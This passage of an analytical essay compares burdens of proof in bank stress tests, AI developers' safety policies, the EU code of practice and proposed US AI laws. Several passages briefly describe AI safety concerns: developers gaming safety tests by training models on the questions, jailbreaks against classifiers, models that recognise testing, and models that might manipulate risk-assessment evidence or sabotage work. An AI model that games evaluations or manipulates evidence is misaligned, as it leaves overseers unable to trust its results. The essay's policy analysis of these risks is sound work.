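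Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to lead its bank supervision, is the most prominent opponent of disclosure. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes his comparison of full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) adds that public comment would push requirements down, because banks would object only where a model overstates their losses. He also expects banks to neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's, so that they all miss the same risks.

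Some evidence suggests that banks gamed the tests even under the old system. Marcia Cornett and colleagues (2020) found that banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter when a test started and let them fall afterwards.

The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr's further warning that published models will go out of date. Their regulator had set out its model in a public regulation, which made the model slow to change, and the Fed's own proposal cites the case as an example of a stale model. But regulators can still update a model after publishing it. They can also neglect a secret model just as easily, and nobody outside the agency would be able to notice.

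In a mathematical model by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (2023), banks game a test that the regulator discloses, but a secret test makes them avoid some investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier, but some disclosure can still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would not do much harm. By the same reasoning, secrecy is worth more when failure would be catastrophic.

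### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would make its stress test more transparent, and banking groups sued it the same month. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Fed, was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The detailed proposal followed in October 2025. The Fed's board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against them.

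The Fed will now invite comments each year on the scenario and any important change to its models. The proposal defined an important change as one that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. It also committed the Fed to publishing the full models every year.

The proposal would also make the test harder to game. The Fed used to test banks' balance sheets as they stood on December 31. It proposed to use September 30 instead and to publish the draft scenario by October 15, so that a bank would learn the scenario only after its balance sheet was fixed. The date for measuring trading positions could be any day in the previous year, and the Fed would reveal it only afterwards. These changes would prevent last-minute adjustments to suit the scenario, but a bank could still slowly shift its business towards assets on which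 the models project smaller losses, because the models stay much the same from year to year. The Fed acknowledges that the tested balance sheets would also be three months older.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that, under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This moves the test closer to maximin over a set of scenarios and makes it harder for a bank to prepare for just one. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's last two annual results, so a bank whose buffer would have been 3% one year and 5% the next will get 4%. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging will also make a bank's buffer rise more slowly when the bank suddenly becomes riskier.

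Barr doubts that requirements will stay at the same level. He calculated that the proposed new models of credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed had already said that a new model of banks' revenue would largely cancel this out. Barr thinks the offset may not last, because the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates, which they now have a reason to make more optimistic. He also complains that the Fed did not try to quantify the effects of gaming, although it conceded that gaming would increase. Without such an estimate, the Fed's conclusion that the benefits justify the costs rests on judgement.

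Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the combined capital of the 32 banks tested in June 2026 fell by less in the scenario than in any test since the 2020 reform. The banks may have become stronger, but the test had also changed, so this result does not settle the argument. In February, Barr (2026) had objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that several changes to the models made the test less severe. To separate the two explanations, the Fed would have to run the 2026 balance sheets through the old models as well.

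The 2026 results also had no effect on capital requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) had decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. Barr saw this as the stagnation he had predicted. After the results, according to 鲍, the large banks paid shareholders record amounts through dividends and buybacks.

Gaming would be an even bigger problem in tests of AI models. A bank needs months or years to rearrange its loans, but a developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train a model on them in days, and the model may then pass without being any safer. The Fed's idea of fixing the balance sheet first would work well here too, with the developer handing over the final version of its model before the testers choose their questions. The testers could publish their methods and old questions but keep the new ones secret, so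 that outsiders could challenge the test's design without developers learning the questions in advance. The testers would need new questions for each model, and they would have to test again if the developer changed the model before release.

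## How AI developers decide when danger cannot be ruled out

The safety policies that AI developers have written for themselves, like bank stress tests, don't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Twelve companies published policies on catastrophic risk after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 both companies released models without knowing whether the models were dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and both treated them as if they were.

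### Thresholds and inconclusive tests

The policies start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for this ability before release. Ordinary safeguards are enough if the model falls clearly short, but a model that reaches the threshold needs better protection against misuse and against theft of its parameters.

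Tests often fail to show whether a model is dangerous. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes Anthropic's rule for such cases as it stood in 2025. The company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

Requiring a company to use stronger safeguards unless it can rule out danger puts the burden of proof on the claim that its model is safe. Suppose tests show only that a model's help to novices is somewhere between slight and serious. Under this rule, the company would use the stronger safeguards, whereas it would use its ordinary ones if it waited for proof of danger. The rule resembles maxmin expected utility in that the company acts as if the model has the most dangerous ability that the evidence doesn't rule out. American law has taken a similar approach to new chemicals since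 2016.

A false alarm under such a rule is a fairly small burden if the safeguards already exist. It is a large one if they don't, because the company then has to hold the model back. Unlike a chemical manufacturer, the company also judges for itself whether it has ruled out the danger.

### The first two uses

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them.

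The most informative test is in the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of the model without safeguards. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

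The result was on the acceptable side, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger. Even an exact ratio would have left much uncertainty about the real danger, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

The ASL-3 protections against misuse are narrow. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The protections mainly target "universal jailbreaks", techniques that repeatedly get past the safeguards and so let someone extract a long series of instructions. They aren't designed to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin.

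Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the parameters fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice the theft.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as having "High" capability in biology. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and calls the decision "a precautionary approach". OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reasoning for the model that followed in August.

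OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High even though, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, it did about as well on tests of dangerous abilities as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High. Caution was reasonable because ChatGPT agent had new tools and could reach more users, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the test results alone.

Neither company showed that its model had crossed the threshold, so both decisions may have been false alarms. Anthropic's protections required some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users. The company said it might remove or adjust them if it later found that the model was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. The European restrictions on pesticides have the same weakness.

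### What companies promise if the safeguards fall short

A "cannot rule out" rule is hardest to keep when the stronger safeguards aren't ready and a rival is about to release a similar model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in each of the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

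On the commitment to stop if safeguards prove inadequate, no company scored above 50%. Four reached that mark, and each had left itself a way out:

| Company | Overall score | Commitment to stop | Limits of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 34% | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording for models in use, and safeguards could drop if a rival lacked them |
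| OpenAI | 33% | "Halt further development" at the highest danger level | Nothing about withdrawing a released model, and a clause on competitors' practices |
| Meta | 21% | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
| xAI | 16% | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Applies only if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it had promised in its policy to share test results. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But a company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible benchmark does not fully explain the low scores.

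The clauses about competitors matter most for catastrophic risk. Anthropic reasoned in its 2025 policy that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. But if three companies sell models that give attackers the same help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing. All three models then stay on sale, although withdrawing all of them would remove the help. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards tied to competitors could weaken across the industry.

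### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the clearest promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level.

Anthropic loosened several smaller commitments before it changed that one. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, and that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. Its policy described abilities that would require more than ASL-3, so outsiders could see what Anthropic claimed to have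 ruled out, but not what protections it would have needed if it hadn't.

Anthropic's published version history (2026) contains other examples. After finishing one round of tests three days late, the company doubled the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

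In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. Version 3 of its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July states that the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

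Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is accurate, and it means the original promise was weaker than many readers assumed. A later clarification adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, so the pause it once promised under stated conditions is now optional.

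The argument about rivals is serious, as the release example showed, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a danger it thought likely but had not observed, so it used precautionary reasoning to justify taking fewer precautions. Anthropic could have addressed the same concern with a narrower exception that applied only once it had shown that a comparable rival model existed.

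### A threshold that Anthropic could no longer rule out

The revision also changed whom inconclusive evidence counts against when Anthropic judges whether a model can automate AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for this ability because such a model could hasten every other danger. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as then defined, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for its most capable models.

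Under the newer policy, the threshold is met "if we determine" that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic determines that AI progress has doubled in speed, or expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective computing grows ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two ordinary years' growth, multiplying effective computing by 81 (9 × 9).

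The words "if we determine" shift the burden of proof. The 2025 rule called for stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was well below the threshold. Under the new definition, the threshold is not met if the evidence is inconclusive. The new definition is still cautious in one respect, because expecting the doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A "cannot rule out" rule would have treated them as having crossed it.

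Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

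### The European code of practice

Anthropic can revise its own policy whenever it likes, but not the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

Recital (g) of the code's safety chapter recognises the precautionary principle, especially for risks that nobody can yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. Companies looking for risks should therefore consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading, as well as what today's models do. Anthropic reasoned this way in November 2026. Recitals explain a text's purpose, however, and the duties are in its numbered measures.

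Measure 4.1 sets out how a company must decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious risk, the company normally has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement resembles Anthropic's abandoned promise to define the next level in advance, and it prevents a company from meeting a new danger with no rule for handling it.

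The company then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, or that the safeguards will fail. Suppose a tier begins when 50% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory step with the model's help. If earlier tests have understated the true figure by up to 15 percentage points, the company should treat a model that scores 35% as having reached the tier.

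The code sets no number for the margin and leaves the company to choose one that is "appropriate". A factor of 10 for pesticides is crude, but anyone can check whether a regulator used it. Outsiders can check an "appropriate" margin only if the company publishes both the figure and the record of past errors behind it.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must fix the problem, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. So a company with inconclusive evidence should not proceed. Unlike Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, the measure does not depend on what rivals do.

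The code therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, but does not require a regulator's approval before release. The company defines acceptable risk, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The companies' own policies also defined acceptable risk poorly. According to Stelling and colleagues, all twelve policies scored below 25% on this criterion, and none stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before the company refused to proceed. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

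That omission is understandable because the probability estimates are so weak, but the lack of limits on things companies can measure is harder to excuse. For instance, no policy requires that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Anthropic's current policy takes a similar approach. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for a stated conclusion, and does not list fixed safeguards for each level. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, the conclusion is that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model.

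Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument, which need different evidence. The simplest is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing. A company can no longer make this argument once tests can't rule the ability out. OpenAI reached this point with ChatGPT agent, when it first based its claim of safety on its safeguards rather than on the model's limits.

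In a control argument, the company accepts that the model may have a dangerous ability and tries to show that safeguards will prevent harm anyway. It has to show that each safeguard works and that they don't all fail together. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attackers and fail independently, one attacker in 1,000 gets through, but if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten does. A company that tested each safeguard separately could miss this hundredfold difference.

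In an alignment argument, a developer tries to show that the model is unlikely to attempt harm even if it could succeed, using evidence such as tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal workings. This argument is the hardest to make, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence. The developer would then need an argument that did not depend on trusting the model under review.

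A safety case covers a stated use, so a company can't rely on a hosted model's safety case when it publishes the weights. For example, the argument that filters block dangerous questions fails once users can remove the filters.

A safety case forces the developer to write down its assumptions, which helps outsiders find the weak ones. Someone still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, so the ambiguity remains. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually set the standard and judge the arguments. A safety case also covers only the dangers its author thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

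The researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that safety cases can control the pace of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that, given the state of risk assessment, people will inevitably dispute whether a model is safe enough. The group would prefer to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which a regulator could measure without judging an argument. But a cap would slow safe and dangerous work alike, so it would produce more false alarms than a good safety case.

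### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic soon used its freedom to pause. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model's parameters. No incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

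The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei wants a law requiring a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, as part of a package that would also let the government block dangerous models.

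In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

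Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting slows a company only a little because its researchers can keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the reason they are small is convincing.

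Anthropic says the delay is meant to let it train its next model under better security and with better methods. Six weeks of work by many additional staff could achieve that even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which would be a small gain on its own. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the work succeeds, because Amodei's announcement gives no measurable standard for ending the delay.

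The pause in releases has the clearer logic. It responds to a specific weakness and protects people directly, because outside attackers can't use a model that Anthropic hasn't released unless somebody steals it. But "until the classifiers improve" is not a measurable condition either. Anthropic could improve on this by publishing in advance the share of attacks the classifiers must stop and a date by which it will decide and give its reasons.

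Critics want a much larger slowdown than Amodei has offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits, and because he believes AI can be built safely. The AI Futures Project would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly only if the negotiations failed.

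## Who must prove what in AI law

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did. A law is harder to change, but legislators have to decide what happens to a model when nobody can prove that it is dangerous or that it is safe. The European Union and three American states have made that decision. In early December 2026, members of Congress were still choosing among half a dozen bills and drafts.

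### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) sets out its burdens of proof in more detail than any other bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. These developers must hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department to review how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally.

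The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

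The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody has thought of, so the bill covers ambiguity but not ignorance. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as 60 deaths in 60 separate accidents. An earlier draft from June lacked this limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

"Material" is the hardest word to apply, because the bill attaches no number to it. In securities law, American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. If they applied that test to the bill, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths could be material, while the same chance of 60 deaths might not be. Officials could then act on unlikely disasters, but they would still need a rough idea of the probability.

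### Weighing benefits against an unknown risk

The auditor has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This expected-value test seems to require a probability of catastrophe, which nobody has.

An auditor can still decide some cases when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. In the release example, the value of full release ranged from −120 to 89, so an auditor couldn't say whether its benefits outweighed its risk. Staged release was worth at least 16, so it would pass. A developer that fails the test can therefore add safeguards until the benefits exceed the risk at every probability the evidence allows.

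The bill does not make clear whether uncertainty should count against the developer. The word "ensure" suggests that it should, which would bring the test close to maxmin expected utility, but "anticipated" suggests that a best estimate is enough. Auditors propose their own methods when they apply for a licence, so they could use different decision rules, and a developer could hire the most lenient one. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring every auditor to use the least favourable credible probability.

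The test also depends on the size of the benefits, which the developer has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5%. If the developer persuades the auditor that the benefits are $100 billion, the limit rises to 1%.

The test also does not cover whether a safer form of release would be better. At a 5% probability of harm, full release is worth 45 and staged release is worth 56.5. Both pass the test, so the developer may choose full release even though it is worth less.

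Failing the test has mild consequences. The auditor reports at least every six months and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. Regulations under the bill could make some corrections compulsory. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for denying the auditor access or failing to report, but sets no fine for a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. It also does not require the auditor to approve a model before its release.

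### Stopping a model for 45 days, then 90

To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster can be far off. A model that could help a terrorist would present a risk today even if the attack were a year away. On a stricter reading, the Secretary would need signs that an attack was about to happen, and by then it might be too late to prevent it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges have decided what such words mean without deferring to the agency.

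The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to demonstrate that "adequate evidence supports the order".
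3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order repeatedly, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

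The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. The weight of that burden depends on the phrase "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. In the rules for suspending government contractors, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. To exclude a contractor for years, officials must meet a higher standard and prove that the misconduct probably happened. If the suspension standard applied to AI, a test showing that a model helped novices with a dangerous step might be enough, even if nobody could say that an attack was likely.

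The hearing is also a weak check, because the Secretary chooses the officer who runs it and makes the final decision. No court can review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. For up to 45 days, a developer therefore has little protection against a Secretary who is mistaken or acting in bad faith.

If the evidence is still inconclusive on day 45, the order ends, and the Secretary can't issue another without materially different facts. The European restrictions on neonicotinoids, by contrast, stayed in force while scientists still disagreed. A developer could try to withhold data until the order expires, although it would risk fines if it denied its auditor access.

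The power is otherwise broad. An order can cover internal use, altered versions of the model and new models trained on its outputs, and violating it can cost $10 million a day. The Secretary may issue one even if no corrective action is available and, unlike the EPA with asbestos, does not have to rule out every milder measure first. But an order cannot recall open weights from people who have already downloaded them.

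The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but no other agency could step in if the Commerce Department failed to act.

Supporters mostly praise what the government would learn. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its auditing provisions and narrower limits on state laws. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* presents the bill as mainly a way to make developers' work visible, with "a big stick" behind it. That description is fair, since officials would see a great deal but could rarely intervene.

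The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

### Persuading a judge first

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before blocking a model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

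Suppose tests put the probability that a model gives novices serious help somewhere between 30% and 70%. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would ask whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable, and the Secretary would have a good chance of winning. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to be persuaded independently and would presumably refuse the petition if unsure. The model would also stay on sale while the court deliberated, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect immediately.

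Under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft omits the harm of leaving the model on sale. A court that considered only one side could not make a sensible comparison. The Commission made the opposite mistake with fipronil, when it failed to examine the costs of acting.

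Critics also dislike the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

The best argument for the draft is that a government could abuse the power to stop models. Hashim, a strong critic of the draft, attributes it to a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. A hostile Secretary could use provisional orders to punish a developer for unrelated reasons, and an independent judge would help prevent that. But Congress could get most of that protection by letting provisional orders take effect immediately and having a judge review them within days.

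Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested later proposals would address some of the other objections. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

### Duties to test, and licences

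US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would bar a company from deploying an advanced AI system unless it took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The company would have to give the testers whatever they needed, which could include the model's code and weights.

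However, the company would only have to take part in the tests, so a model could do badly and still go on sale. The results would still give officials and the public evidence that they now lack, and the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. This is a reasonable first step if the main problem is missing evidence, but it leaves a gap if the first tests reveal something alarming. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

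Another group of senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating at the same time. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, which would put part of the burden of proof on the developer. But what counts as reasonable is unclear for a new technology, and courts often look to what similar companies do. If every developer had the same weak safeguard, each could cite the others' practice to argue that its own was reasonable.

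The government could also block some models, with federal courts involved. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge the decision in court, so the government would act first and the company would have to sue. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they published no text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

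Other lawmakers have since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so inconclusive evidence would keep the model off the market, as it does for drugs. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

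In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before any release or internal use, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

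Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills, but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers, however, would start almost immediately, so until the standards existed, officials would have to decide in emergencies what "unacceptably dangerous" meant.

A licensing system also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for federal pre-release tests that could not block a model and would let the developer release it if testing ran late. The proposal resembles American drug law between 1938 and 1962, which allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA did not act in time, except that the FDA had the power to object. If a model instead had to stay off the market until the regulator acted, a staff shortage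 could block its release unintentionally. The EPA's backlog of new chemicals shows that this is a realistic danger.

The White House has relied on agreements. An executive order in June directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, after the administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). In December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to meet further deadlines in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers already need something like approval, but what they must prove to get it isn't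 set out in any statute.

### Europe's powers and its first inquiries

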